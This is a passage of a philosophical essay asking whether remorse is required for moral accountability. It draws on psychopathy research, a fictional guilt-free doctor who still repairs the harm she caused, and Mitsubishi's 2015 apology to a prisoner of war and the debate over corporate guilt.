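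Nobody in this experiment wronged anyone; the men regretted losing points. Baskin-Sommers told ScienceBlog, in *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions*, that psychopaths can have negative emotions if the situation affects them. The study therefore doesn't show that Leon could feel remorse about Mrs Hall. Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds* reports that the researchers also compared degrees of psychopathic traits, and a gambler with a high questionnaire score may be quite unlike a convicted offender with a diagnosis.

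The result still bears on remorse, because people often defend painful feelings about the past by saying they make us behave better. These men had the painful feeling, but it did little to change their next decision. If remorse can have just as little effect, then giving Leon remorse and changing nothing else would not make his next victim safer.

An experiment on guilt comes closer to Leon's situation. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* reports that the second players also said how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. Those with higher scores on one psychopathy questionnaire expected less guilt (a correlation of −0.33), and those with higher scores on one part of it returned less money (−0.26). Scores on a second questionnaire had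 no reliable link with guilt. Caring little about future guilt may therefore be connected with letting people down, but the connection is modest and depends on how researchers measure psychopathy.

### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

Most philosophers who write about psychopaths imagine a purer case than any these experiments found. Their psychopath reasons well and knows what hurts people, but can't see the hurt as a reason not to cause it. Perhaps few people with the diagnosis fit this description, but suppose that Leon does.

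In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Gary Watson argues that someone like Leon has only one of the two kinds of responsibility he had distinguished in earlier work. Cheating Mrs Hall expresses what Leon cares about, so we can fault his character and call him callous or cruel. But we can't hold him accountable, because he can't be a party to moral demands. He doesn't see Mrs Hall's interests as giving her a claim on him, and he can't make such claims himself, except as a way of getting what he wants. If someone cheated him, he might well protest that it was unfair, but only because he had noticed that such protests get results.

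Shoemaker (2011) divides responsibility into three kinds. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses his cares or commitments. He is answerable for it if it reflects his judgement about what reasons he had, so that it makes sense to ask why he did it rather than something else. He is accountable for it if others can fittingly demand better of him and resent him for falling short. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires being able to appreciate what the act was like for them, so the psychopath meets the first two conditions but not the third.

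To be answerable in Shoemaker's sense, Leon only has to be able to give his reasons for what he did. If Mrs Hall's daughter asked why he chose her mother, he could truthfully reply that he needed money and that her mother trusts people. He would be giving the daughter his reasons without treating her as someone he owed a justification. Owning a failure requires treating her that way too, so Leon can be answerable without owning his failure.

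Levy reaches a similar conclusion about blame by looking at what psychopaths intend. He thinks the strength of our resentment should depend on an act's moral content, meaning what the agent aimed at and which considerations he knew of and took to be relevant. Someone who feels the force of a reason but sets it aside expresses more ill will than someone who never sees it as a reason. For Levy, the psychopath is like an anthropologist who knows the rules of the community she is visiting but doesn't regard them as binding on her.

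To support the comparison, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by failing to help catch an escaped slave. We wouldn't condemn him, because the rule gave him no genuine moral reason to help. Levy says that when the same man breaks a genuine moral rule, that rule also looks to him like something other people happen to insist on, so his ignorance seems to excuse him then too.

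Levy's other argument concerns what it is to be a person. People live by plans that stretch over years, and harming them is especially serious because it disrupts those plans. Some psychopaths seem unable to imagine themselves in the past or future. One prisoner said that he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Levy argues that a psychopath who can't grasp what it is to shape a life can't intend the harm of wrecking somebody else's. He admits that this won't excuse psychopaths who plan well, and Leon's frauds take some planning. He also allows that the relevant abilities may come in degrees, in which case blame should come in degrees too.

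Matthew Talbert thinks that a psychopath can deserve blame even if he is incapable of moral understanding. Leon knows that Mrs Hall will be frightened and poor, and he judges that this doesn't count against taking her money. That judgement is contemptuous of her, whether or not he could have made a better one, and she has good reason to resent it. This is a strong reply to the example of the slave, because the man who doesn't join the hunt disregards a rule without doing anybody an injustice. Leon disregards Mrs Hall's fear, which he knows about even if he doesn't see why it matters.

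Dana Nelkin, in "Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility" (2015), rejects Watson and Shoemaker's compromise. She argues that psychopaths, as philosophers describe them, are blameworthy in neither of Watson's senses. If someone can't appreciate that another person's pain matters, his indifference to it isn't the vice it would be in someone who can. A cat playing with a mouse isn't cruel in the way a boy doing the same would be. This argument is hard to extend to Leon because he knows so much more than a cat. He can describe his victim's feelings accurately and predict what she will do about them.

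Talbert and Watson may not disagree as much as they seem to. Hieronymi holds that resentment is a protest against the suggestion that people may treat one like this. If so, Mrs Hall can reasonably protest whether or not Leon can see why she objects. But a demand, at least on Darwall's account, presupposes that the person addressed can see it as a reason. Talbert may therefore be right about blaming a pure psychopath, and Watson about making demands of him. Only the demands would make him a participant whom others can call on to answer, and a call for an apology is one such demand.

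### Remorse and concern for reasons

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume have used psychopaths as evidence that moral concern depends on empathy. In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), Jeanette Kennett tested this argument by considering autistic people. Many of them find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet they are often conscientious and care a great deal about treating people properly. Blair himself reported in 1996 that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional rules.

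An autistic woman, Mia, might tell a colleague that his talk was dull and not notice that he is hurt. When someone explains, she is dismayed, asks what she should have said, and remembers it next time. Leon reads people far better than Mia does, which is how he cheats them. He saw at once that Mrs Hall was anxious about her roof. But Mia, unlike Leon, is ready to treat another person's hurt, once she knows about it, as a reason to act differently.

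Kennett concludes that moral agency depends on concern for reasons rather than on empathy. This view is closer to Kant's than to Hume's. It also suggests that we look for remorse in a wrongdoer because it is good evidence of concern for reasons. We aren't present when Leon decides whom to cheat next, but we can see whether hearing what he did to Mrs Hall troubles him. If he winced, we would take it as a sign that her loss mattered to him.

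The comparison doesn't settle whether someone could have the concern and never feel remorse, because Mia does feel bad when she learns what she has done. Nor is it clear that she lacks empathy in the sense that matters to Hume. Many autistic people respond strongly to another person's distress once they recognise it, so their difficulty may be in noticing feelings rather than sharing them. Victoria McGeer also replied that the autistic people in Kennett's examples aren't moved by reason alone, since some are passionately attached to order and to rules that make sense. If McGeer is right, members may need to feel something about the norms they live by, but it could be a love of fairness or a hatred of disorder rather than remorse.

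### Which kind of membership Leon loses

If full standing in the moral community requires a capacity for guilt, Leon by definition lacks that standing. He can still hold some commitments. If someone shows him that he has the wrong time for a train, he may accept the correction and be more careful, which is all that Bilgrami requires of someone committed to a belief. But Leon has no such commitment to the norm against cheating neighbours, because criticism for breaking it doesn't prepare him to do better.

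He may also be accountable in some practices and not in others. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols observe that we blame and punish people for breaking conventional rules, and ask why we can't blame and punish psychopaths on the same basis. Leon knows what a speed limit is, keeps to it when he has reason to, and can contest a fine. A traffic court doesn't need to know whether he feels remorse or thinks speeding would be wrong without a law. Levy would answer that we take conventions seriously partly because breaking them upsets other people's plans, and that Leon doesn't grasp this either. That may make him a worse driver, but the police, the court and other drivers can still hold him to the rules.

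Promises and loans are harder, because Leon owes Mrs Hall the money and hasn't just broken a rule. Two variations on his case help to show what has gone wrong. Suppose first that Leon is wretched after every fraud, lies awake thinking about his victims, and cheats again when he is short of money. His victims would be right never to lend him anything, but they could still reproach him, and he would know what they meant. We treat remorseful gamblers and drinkers this way, and we don't usually say that they have left the moral community. So a person seems to remain accountable however long he fails to learn.

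Now suppose that Leon never feels anything, but that when Mrs Hall's daughter tells him he had no right to the money, he sees that she is correct and stops cheating people for that reason. His friends might find him hard to love, but he would have responded to her complaint, so nobody would need to manage him instead of complaining to him. He too seems accountable, despite the missing feeling. Unlike both these men, the original Leon cannot take a victim's complaint as a reason. His coldness and his repeated frauds are both evidence of this, though each would be weak evidence alone.

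None of the main experiments tested this ability directly. Blair and Aharoni asked prisoners to classify acts, Cima asked men what they would do in imaginary emergencies, and Baskin-Sommers measured reactions to the men's own losses. Even in the trust game, the player who handed over the money had no chance to object. A better experiment would let a participant take advantage of someone and then vary who complains, as in the test with the allergic guest and the stranger. Until someone runs this experiment with diagnosed offenders, we won't know how many of them are like the philosophers' Leon.

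That uncertainty also affects Fleig-Goldstein's claim that nobody is both competent and beyond reform. Leon looks like a counterexample because he is skilful, well informed and apparently incorrigible, but the diagnosis is a poor guide to who is incorrigible. *Exploring the neural correlates* reports that psychopathic offenders have more than twice the risk of reoffending, but many may still not reoffend. Reiss, Meux and Grubin studied 89 men from an English high-security hospital, followed most of them after release, and found that checklist scores predicted none of the outcomes they examined, including reoffending. The men weren't a random sample and all had a legal classification of "psychopathic disorder", so the finding may not hold elsewhere. In *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions* (2016), Baskin-Sommers told Medical Xpress that the capacity for regret gives those who treat psychopaths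 "something to work with".

A philosopher can stipulate that nothing will ever change Leon, but what follows depends on why nothing will. If he could take Mrs Hall's complaint as a reason and always chooses not to, it is hard to see why reform is impossible rather than very unlikely. If he couldn't, he lacks an ability that accountability requires, and Fleig-Goldstein can say that he was never competent with this norm, even if he is clever about money. The claim survives, but it is difficult to apply, because a man who refuses to listen may behave for years just like one who is unable to. Mrs Hall's daughter doesn't know which kind of man Leon is, and one of her few ways of finding out is to demand an answer from him.

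## The person who rejects guilt but repairs the harm

Leon can't see a victim's complaint as a reason, so his case doesn't isolate the lack of remorse. Irene, a hospital doctor, understands complaints well. In a hurry one evening, she skips a check that the ward requires and gives a patient, Samir, ten times the right dose of a heart drug. He spends nine days in intensive care and loses a month's wages. As soon as he can talk, she tells him that she skipped the check and gave him the wrong dose, and that it was her fault. "I apologise," she says. She pays him the lost wages herself and changes the procedure so that nobody can take the drug from its cupboard until two people have entered the same dose.

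Some weeks later, Samir asks whether she still feels bad about it. She says she doesn't. As a young doctor she lay awake over her mistakes, but she came to believe that the pain didn't help her patients, and over the years she trained herself out of it. Unlike a psychopath, she can feel remorse and has reasons for rejecting it.

### A second misery

Irene's view is at least as old as Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), which denies that repentance is a virtue. Spinoza defines repentance as pain that accompanies the idea of something we believe we did by a free decision. He thinks it rests on a mistake, because nobody makes free decisions of that kind. He also thinks that someone who repents is "doubly wretched or infirm", because first a bad desire overcomes him and then pain does.

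Spinoza answers the objection that people might need repentance to behave better by arguing that reason alone could lead us to do anything such an emotion makes us do. A doctor might rewrite a procedure out of repentance, but she might also do it because she knows the old one lets people get hurt, and that knowledge was enough for Irene.

Spinoza then concedes that repentance does most people more good than harm, because few live by reason. He therefore thinks the prophets were right to recommend it. He also thinks a person who feels shame is better than a shameless one with no wish to live honourably. He compares shame to pain in a wound, which is a good sign because it shows that the flesh isn't dead.

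Irene's case depends on whether she is right about herself. If reason governs her less than she thinks, she has rejected guilt that would have been useful to her. Spinoza also warns that very proud people are very ignorant of themselves, and that pride is harder to cure than dejection because it is pleasant. A doctor who skipped a check ought to take this seriously. Irene's best answer is the new lock on the cupboard, because it will work even when she isn't being reasonable.

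Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, is the best-known recent critic of regret. Briley (2019), in *The Normative Justifications of Regret*, summarises Bittner's argument as the claim that regret only adds a second pain to the pain of the original act. This works well for someone who regrets a bad investment, but in Irene's case the first pain was Samir's, so remorse would not make her miserable twice. One could restate the argument by adding up everybody's pain, since Samir's nine days plus Irene's sleepless nights are worse than the nine days alone. That shows that remorse adds pain, but not that it wouldn't also benefit Irene or Samir.

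At least one philosopher, Gilbert Harman, has described himself in terms that would fit Irene. Clarke and Rawling report in *Reason to Feel Guilty* that he claims never to feel guilt, except in the trivial sense of believing that he has acted wrongly. In the summary of a talk, *Guilt and shame in philosophy and psychology* (2010), Harman asks whether people who aren't susceptible to guilt can be moral, and whether we should raise children to be susceptible to it. According to *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, he has argued that basically moral people may never have serious feelings of guilt and can still consistently act well. If so, it seems reasonable for such people to try to do without the pain of guilt.

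### Sorrow in place of guilt

Irene might also appeal to Derk Pereboom, who thinks nobody ever deserves blame in what he calls the basic sense. To deserve blame in this sense is to deserve it just because one knowingly did wrong, whatever good or harm the blame would do. Pereboom argues that we lack the control this would require, whether our actions result from earlier causes or partly from chance. Guilt seems to include the thought that one deserves blame, so if he is right, guilt seems to be mistaken too.

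In *Free Will, Love, and Anger*, Pereboom (2009) proposes a replacement for guilt. The wrongdoer accepts that she did wrong, feels deep sorrow that she was the one who did it, and resolves not to do it again. She can still apologise, because on his account an apology signifies that she recognises the wrong, wishes she hadn't done it, and is committed to improving.

Other people can still call her to account. Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, say that we may ask a wrongdoer why she acted as she did, demand an apology and request reform. They justify this by the right of those she harmed to protect themselves, and by everyone's interest in her improvement and in reconciliation. Pereboom's later book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021) treats blame as a moral protest that aims at reform and reconciliation. A whole community could therefore give up the idea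 of deserved guilt and still hold its members to norms.

Shaun Nichols doubts that resolve is strong enough to replace the emotions Pereboom wants to do without. He points out that many teenagers think they risk hell by having sex and have it anyway. His best evidence is an economic game in which players can put money into a common fund, which helps the group but costs the contributor. By the tenth round, players were contributing less than 20% of what they could. The experimenters then let them pay to punish one another, and contributions jumped to over 60% and soon reached 90%. Nichols attributes the punishment to anger and concludes that anger is a powerful way to secure cooperation.

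Pereboom answers that fear of punishment is a poor motive for cooperating, and that adults can act on sadness when they combine it with resolve. The experiment also matters less to Irene's case than it seems to. The players contributed more because other people might punish them, and the game didn't measure their guilt. Irene rejects guilt, but she hasn't asked Samir to stop being angry.

Nichols also objects that "regret" is too vague to tell whether it could serve the function of guilt. Pereboom responds with a comparison from Hilary Bok. When a relationship collapses, we feel heartbreak because we loved the person, not because we are punishing ourselves. Similarly, someone who breaks a standard she sincerely lives by has slighted something she values, and Bok says that knowing this "must be painful".

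Irene and Pereboom differ here. He denies that she deserves to suffer, but he expects her to be sad. If Bok is right, Irene's calm is evidence that she doesn't value her patients' safety as much as she says.

I think Bok's "must" is too strong. Pereboom mentions Buddhist and Christian communities that train their members to feel less anger, and he doesn't suppose they stop caring about injustice. If training can separate anger from a concern for justice, it might also separate sorrow from a concern for patients. For most of us sorrow and concern go together, so Samir is right to wonder about Irene. But he can also consider her conduct, and it is hard to explain why she would pay his wages and rebuild the procedure if she didn't care what happened to him.

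### What she did to Samir

In the argument so far, remorse is a pain that follows once a person knows what she has done. Raimond Gaita, who puts remorse at the centre of moral life in *Good and Evil*, thinks it is closer to a way of knowing. According to *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality*, he understands remorse as remembering the moral meaning of what one did. He also holds that we can't see a situation as morally problematic unless it would make sense for the person who caused it to feel remorse.

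*Evil* (2023), a commentary on the book, compares a wrongdoer's failure of understanding to what Wittgenstein called aspect blindness. The wrongdoer doesn't see the other person as fully human, with a capacity for pain and a worth equal to his own. In Gaita's phrase, he fails to see the other as "an intelligible object of someone's love".

Irene says she knows what she did, and Gaita's account raises the question of what she knows. She might mean that she departed from the procedure and that a patient's heart rhythm became unstable. That describes an error that could have involved any patient. Or she might mean that she nearly killed Samir, whose daughter slept in a hospital corridor for nine nights. It is much harder to imagine her saying this in the same tone of voice. She and Gaita disagree about whether anyone could fully take in the second description and feel nothing.

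Even if nobody could, it wouldn't follow that members of a practice have to feel remorse. Gaita requires that remorse make sense, and it would make sense for Irene to feel it. The commentary also lists remorse as only one of three ways a person can come to see someone else as fully human, along with conversation and the example of somebody's goodness. Irene might have learned what an overdose is like by listening to Samir.

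TimesLIVE's *Before forgiveness there must come remorse and apologies* (2014) connects remorse more directly with membership. It discusses perpetrators in South Africa who could confess without the threat of punishment, and contrasts feeling one's guilt with acknowledging it "at a merely intellectual level". The article gives the hypothetical case of a perpetrator who hands over a list of the evil deeds he took part in under orders. It argues that he excluded himself from "the realm of moral humanity" by taking part, and that he can feel remorse only if he recognises this.

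Irene's acknowledgement is intellectual too, but unlike her, the man with the list excuses himself by adding that he was following orders, so he hasn't really owned what he did. The idea of exclusion also fits atrocities far better than a careless dose. Nobody would say that Irene left the moral community when she skipped the check, so she doesn't need remorse to bring her back.

In "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels terrible in a way that no bystander could, however sorry the bystander is. Williams called this agent-regret, and people who feel it often want to make amends. The driver's friends will tell him, rightly, that he couldn't have helped it, but they would be uneasy if he agreed too quickly.

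Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* discusses the real case of Darin Strauss, who at eighteen killed a classmate whose bicycle swerved across two lanes into the path of his car. The police found that he wasn't at fault, and he didn't blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades because he "had killed someone". Irene's case is the reverse, since she is at fault but doesn't feel guilty.

Most people don't find Strauss's feelings absurd, even though he had been driving safely and had nothing to correct. This suggests that such feelings are good for more than preventing a repetition. So when Irene says that remorse wouldn't help her patients, she hasn't shown that nothing is missing. But if a driver killed a child and shrugged it off, we would think him cold and still believe that the rules of the road applied to him.

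Williams also wrote one of the plainest statements that remorse is necessary. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he says that an agent who never felt remorse, self-reproach or guilt would not belong to the morality system, his name for a particular way of thinking built around obligation and blame. He thought we would be better off without it. Someone who left it could still care about other people and answer to them. Irene may have gone some way towards leaving the morality system, but that does not mean she has left every practice in which people hold one another to norms.

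### Deserving to feel guilty

Other philosophers connect blame with guilt so closely that Irene's attitude looks like an evasion. In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson argues that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. He reaches this view by rejecting two others. The first is that people are blameworthy when resentment towards them is accurate, because they really did show ill will. Carlsson objects that expressing resentment can hurt, and its accuracy doesn't establish that we may express it. The second is that people are blameworthy when they deserve to have others express resentment towards them. But a scolding can devastate one person and barely affect another, so two people who are equally to blame could receive the same scolding without both getting what they deserve.

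Guilt avoids the second problem because pain is part of the feeling. "If it doesn't hurt, it isn't guilt," Carlsson writes, so people who feel equally guilty suffer equally. He can also justify expressing resentment, since a wrongdoer who accepts that she deserves to feel guilty can hardly object when somebody's anger makes her feel that way. In a note he quotes Gideon Rosen on a wrongdoer who sincerely and cheerfully promises to do better but shows no remorse. Rosen says this frustrates a desire implicit in resentment. Irene isn't cheerful, but Samir would probably recognise the frustration.

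Randolph Clarke reverses the order of explanation and thinks that people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy. In their joint paper, Clarke and Rawling distinguish two kinds of reason for having an emotion. If a dangerous animal is more likely to attack someone who fears it, that is a reason not to fear it. But the fact that it is dangerous is still a reason to fear it, because danger makes fear a fitting response.

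Irene's argument is entirely about the effects of remorse. But even if remorse does no good, she carelessly poisoned a man, and that makes guilt fitting. This seems to me the best reply to her, and to anyone who infers that regret is unreasonable because it is useless.

The reply doesn't show that Irene ought to feel guilty all things considered. Clarke and Rawling accept that guilt can get in the way of what people have to do, and that someone who has felt guilty enough, for long enough, may have no reason to keep feeling guilty. On the evening of the overdose, Irene had good reason to stay calm because she had a ward full of patients. It is harder to see what could have outweighed her reason to feel guilty on every evening since.

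Dana Nelkin imagines a population of creatures like Irene. These No Guilt Creatures care about others as we do, and when they do wrong they make amends and resolve to do better, but they never feel guilty. Nelkin suggests that, other things being equal, their world is better than ours. Clarke and Rawling reply that it depends on whether the creatures can feel guilt. If they are another species without that capacity, they have no reason to feel guilty, and the question of whether they deserve to doesn't arise. They are different from us but not defective. If they are people like us who could feel guilty, they are failing to respond to a reason for guilt.

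Carlsson's definition and the reply about another species together give an argument that members must at least be capable of guilt. If being blameworthy means deserving guilt, and creatures that can't feel guilt can't deserve it, then such creatures are never blameworthy, no matter how well they understand complaints or how generously they make amends. This is a better argument for the capacity version of the remorse requirement than any we can draw from Darwall's account of demands.

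This argument is only as strong as Carlsson's definition, though. *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing* (2022) argues that a wider range of cases counts against the definition, because blame doesn't presuppose that its target deserves to feel guilty and needn't aim at making anyone suffer. Accountability also covers more than deserving blame. If one of these creatures gave Samir the wrong dose, he could demand an explanation and get one, and the creature would treat his demand as a reason to put things right. It would be strange to say that Samir was only managing the creature and not holding it accountable.

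Irene, however, can feel guilty, and on these accounts she deserves to. That makes her blameworthy, and only someone who is already accountable can be blameworthy.

### Samir's remaining complaint

Irene told Samir what she had done, accepted it as her own fault and disowned it. Her apology is complete if an apology needs only these things, but not if it has to include remorse. It also has everything Pereboom says an apology signifies, provided she can wish she hadn't done something without being sad about it.

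Searle's sincerity condition would be a problem for Irene if she had said she felt terrible. Clarke and Rawling remark in passing that the No Guilt Creatures presumably never sincerely say they're sorry. But Irene said "I apologise", and when Samir asked about her feelings, she told him the truth, though he may have hoped for more.

Samir can't reasonably complain that Irene is likely to do it again. He might complain that he suffered and she didn't. Carlsson thinks that if a wrongdoer deserves to feel guilty, other people have some reason to make her feel it. Nelkin tests this by imagining someone who can make others feel guilty just by looking at them, and an offender who has resolved never to repeat the offence. Nelkin thinks there would be no reason to use the look on this offender. Clarke and Rawling think there would be a reason, though probably not a sufficient one, and that the offender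 would be within her rights to block the look if she could. If they are right, Irene may deserve the pain of guilt without owing it to Samir.

Samir would have a better complaint if Irene's calm were disrespectful. Mason (2015), in *What is the Virtuous Emotional Response to our Wrongdoing?*, argues that we ought to feel bad about our wrongs because feeling bad is part of being respectful, whether or not it does any good. Luth (2014) argues that people who have breached the basic duty of respect can have obligations to feel certain emotions, even towards strangers. On such views, Irene might be obliged to feel bad as well as to pay Samir his wages.

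I think this is half right. Samir is entitled to have what happened to him matter to Irene. With most people we would look for that in their feelings, but he isn't entitled to the feelings themselves. If she had kept glancing at her watch while she apologised, he would have had a good complaint, even if she had gone home and wept.

Samir could learn more from how Irene treats other people's mistakes. Carlsson points out that if I think it appropriate to blame someone else for an act, I must also think it appropriate to blame myself for the same act in the same circumstances. Suppose a pharmacist skips a check and gives Irene's mother the wrong tablets. If Irene is furious and wants him to feel dreadful, she doesn't really believe that remorse is useless. She has made an exception for herself, which Samir can justly resent. If she wants from the pharmacist only what she gave Samir, her view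 of how people should live with their mistakes is consistent, and Samir may simply disagree with it.

Suppose Samir tells her so, and says that she ought to feel something. She understands this as a criticism and gives him her reasons. He replies that she is being proud, or that she has misunderstood what remorse is, and she might come to agree. They are having a real argument, which Strawson thought we could only pretend to have with someone we were managing. Samir's complaint is about her character, and he can make it directly to her because she is a member. A hospital deciding whether she should go on prescribing would want to know whether she reports and fixes her errors, while a friend deciding whether to confide in her might want to know whether those errors trouble her.

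## Mitsubishi's apology to a prisoner of war

Unlike Irene, who had trained herself out of feeling remorse, a company can't feel anything. Yet companies apologise, and the people they have wronged sometimes accept. If companies are members of the moral community, then some members never feel remorse.

James Murphy, an American airman, surrendered to the Japanese at Bataan, in the Philippines, in April 1942. He survived the forced march that followed and the voyage to Japan, and spent about a year in 1944 and 1945 mining copper for the Mitsubishi Mining Company. According to Warner, in *A Case Study In How To Apologize For A War Crime*, he endured hunger, beatings and threats. Once, when he was too ill to walk, others dragged him the two miles from the camp to the mine, and the bosses put him to work anyway. He had nightmares after the war and thought an apology might help. He wanted somebody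 to say sorry and promise not to do it again.

### Two apologies

In 2009 the Japanese ambassador to the United States, Ichiro Fujisaki, spoke to a group of former prisoners in a hotel ballroom in Texas. He offered a "heartfelt apology" to many people, including prisoners of war, everyone who had died during the war or after it, and their families. Half of the former prisoners stood and applauded, while the other half turned their backs and, as Murphy remembered it, walked out. LeBar writes that Murphy left with them, but Warner, who interviewed Murphy, says he stayed and didn't applaud.

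The Japanese writer Kinue Tokudome thought the former prisoners wanted an acknowledgement of the crimes rather than a display of shame. She wrote to 14 companies that had used prisoners' labour, and only Mitsubishi Materials, the mining company's successor, replied. In 2006 its lawyers had told a Japanese court that admitting to forced labour would leave Japan with a "mistaken burden of the soul" for centuries. Now the company was willing to apologise, but wanted to know beforehand that the prisoners would accept. One of its directors, Yukio Okamoto, explained that it would otherwise face more criticism. Murphy was the only one of its former prisoners well enough to travel. He knew that some of those who had died would never have accepted, but after much hesitation he agreed.

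They met in Los Angeles on 19 July 2015, when Murphy was 94, while reporters waited downstairs. Hikaru Kimura, a senior executive, described how sick and injured prisoners had worked through freezing winters without enough food, water, medical treatment or sanitation. Then he and six colleagues stood, faced Murphy and bowed from the waist. Murphy found it almost embarrassing because he "wasn't expecting so much feeling".

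At the public ceremony afterwards, Murphy called the apology "very, very sincere" (Sanders, 2015). *Mitsubishi Corporation's Apology to American WWII Prisoners of War* (Capps, 2015), a tribute to Murphy by his representative in Congress, includes the full statements. Murphy said an acceptable apology must admit the wrong, show deep remorse and give an assurance that the wrong won't happen again, and that this one did all three. Kimura also announced that the company had given $50,000 to a museum in West Virginia that keeps the prisoners' records.

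LeBar thinks the feeling in the 2015 apology convinced Murphy that it was sincere, and Murphy did list remorse among his criteria. But that apology differed from the ambassador's in other ways too. The ambassador represented a government and spoke to almost everyone who had suffered in the war, while Kimura represented the company that had run the mine and told one of its miners what the company had done to him. Murphy might have accepted Kimura's apology even if Kimura had shown much less emotion.

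### Whose feeling Murphy met

LeBar uses the case to point out a tension between two widely held claims. The first is that corporations are full members of the moral community in their own right, not just because the people in them are. The second is that members must be capable of the full range of reactive attitudes. If both are true, Mitsubishi itself must be capable of the attitudes its apology expressed. The company could have issued a written statement, but it needed people to stand in front of Murphy and bow, as they did that day. If Mitsubishi can't have such attitudes itself, either it isn't a full member or full members don't need them.

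The company took responsibility for the wrong done to Murphy but felt nothing itself. Its executives in the room did feel something, though it is hard to say what, because they hadn't wronged him. Kimura was born after the war. He had worked for the company for 34 years and had read Murphy's memoirs, but he had taken no part in starving prisoners, so he had no wrong of his own to feel remorse about.

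Kimura's words can be read as a personal apology or as the company's. In the version Warner reports, he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being", which no company could truthfully say. The English text Capps reproduces has "our deepest sense of ethical responsibility" instead, and in it Kimura apologizes on behalf of Mitsubishi Materials.

LeBar considers making corporations second-class members, but he worries that the same reasoning would demote human beings who have difficulty with feelings. He also rejects dropping the requirement of reactive attitudes, because he thinks we could not then explain why the apology mattered. He prefers to reinterpret what it is for a company to have an attitude. Peter French, who has defended the moral standing of corporations since the 1970s, pointed out that a company's rules can turn an employee's act into an act of the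 company, and suggested that they might do something similar for feelings. On LeBar's version of this idea, Mitsubishi authorised its executives to express remorse on its behalf, so their remorse counts as Mitsubishi's.

I think the comparison with acts fails. If a manager signs a contract that she privately thinks is foolish, she still binds the company, because rules can settle what a signature counts as. If Kimura had bowed without feeling remorse, the rules could still have made it Mitsubishi's bow, but they couldn't have created any remorse. LeBar accepts this, and says that full membership requires "actual flesh-and-blood human beings" who have the feelings. But then it is unclear why those people's feelings should help the company qualify. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen suggested that employees might feel things vicariously for a company, as she would feel embarrassed for her husband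 if he slipped and fell. But LeBar himself replies that a company, unlike her husband, has no point of view to share.

If feelings can be borrowed, Leon might try to hire a tender-hearted assistant to weep in front of Mrs Hall. In a footnote, LeBar says that a psychopathic entrepreneur can't be represented in this way, because only a corporation has a way of making decisions that is distinct from those of its individual members. That explains why a company needs representatives and Leon doesn't, but not why borrowed remorse should satisfy Murphy when Mrs Hall would rightly say that the tears were the assistant's.

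Murphy's reaction is also better evidence about what makes an apology succeed than about membership. He said the prisoners had wanted this apology for 70 years. All that time they believed the company owed them one, although nobody had yet felt anything on its behalf.

### A company that acts as guilt would make it act

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that a company's capacity for guilt need not depend on its employees' feelings. They first point out that a company adopts positions and goals, revises them when the evidence changes, and acts on them even when many of its employees disagree. They think these positions and goals do everything that beliefs and desires need to do in a rational agent. They then ask what guilt needs to do in a moral agent, and whether a company could have states that do the same.

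Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemical manufacturer. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and a quick internal investigation suggests the accusation may be right.

| What guilt involves in a person | What Acme does |
|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame for something bad | The board reviews the findings and votes that Acme is responsible |
| Keeping one's attention on the failure | Acme hires a consultant to find out what caused the pollution |
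| Sadness, anger at oneself and a readiness to submit | Acme reprimands the managers responsible and becomes almost obsequious about other environmental matters |
| Expressing regret, accepting harsh treatment and bearing the cost of amends | Acme apologises, donates to causes connected with the river and starts assessing the damage so that it can clean it up |
| Being disposed to change one's ways | Employees take more care, colleagues encourage them, and care becomes the norm |
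| Doing all this because one was at fault, and not only because it pays | Acme holds that this is what one does after causing harm, even at some cost |

The last row matters most, because without it Acme would be a calculating agent that makes amends only to avoid penalties. Björnsson and Hess accept that protecting its image may have been Acme's original reason for adopting a policy of taking responsibility. But people may also have evolved guilt because it was useful, and they can still apologise simply because they were at fault.

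All this could happen even if nobody at Acme felt guilty or believed that Acme had polluted the river. The directors decide what position Acme should take, given its commitments and the evidence, and the employees act on it.

An obvious objection is that a company doesn't feel the pain of remorse. Björnsson and Hess reply that in people, this feeling keeps attention on the wrong and motivates them to put it right, apart from any fear of punishment, and that a company can achieve the same through policies, training and promotions. If the feeling has some further role that a responsible agent can't do without, they say, it is up to the sceptic to identify it.

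Someone who agrees with Carlsson that guilt has to hurt will say that the wrongdoer deserves the pain itself. Björnsson and Hess suggest that a company has a counterpart of pain, because changing its values puts it in conflict with its own habits, which it wants to avoid. I find this unconvincing. A new accounting system also disrupts a company, and nobody would think that this made the company suffer for its wrongs. Their better reply is that an agent with the right motives and the ability to notice moral considerations is a fitting target of indignation, whether or not it suffers.

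Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, objects that Acme's apology is too mechanical. If it follows automatically from a policy and nobody in the company feels guilt on its behalf, she thinks Acme has accepted only that it caused the damage, and hasn't really apologised. She compares this to a robot dealing with workplace bullying. Procedures can handle the kinds of wrong their writers foresaw. When a new form of cyberbullying appears, people have to recognise it as bullying before any procedure can help, and Hormio doubts that a company would spend time on this if none of its members were moved by guilt.

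Björnsson and Hess could reply that Acme may hire people with a good practical understanding of guilt to look out for such cases. But that would concede much of Hormio's point, since these people presumably understand guilt because they can feel it themselves.

Hormio calls companies moral actors, meaning that they can hold and express moral positions of their own without being moral agents. An online retailer that neglects safety in its warehouses expresses the position that its workers' health isn't a priority, even if each director privately cares about it. Unlike a stone with an insult written on it, the retailer can change its position when workers argue with it. Although the company gets this responsiveness from its members, Hormio thinks we can hold the company itself fully responsible.

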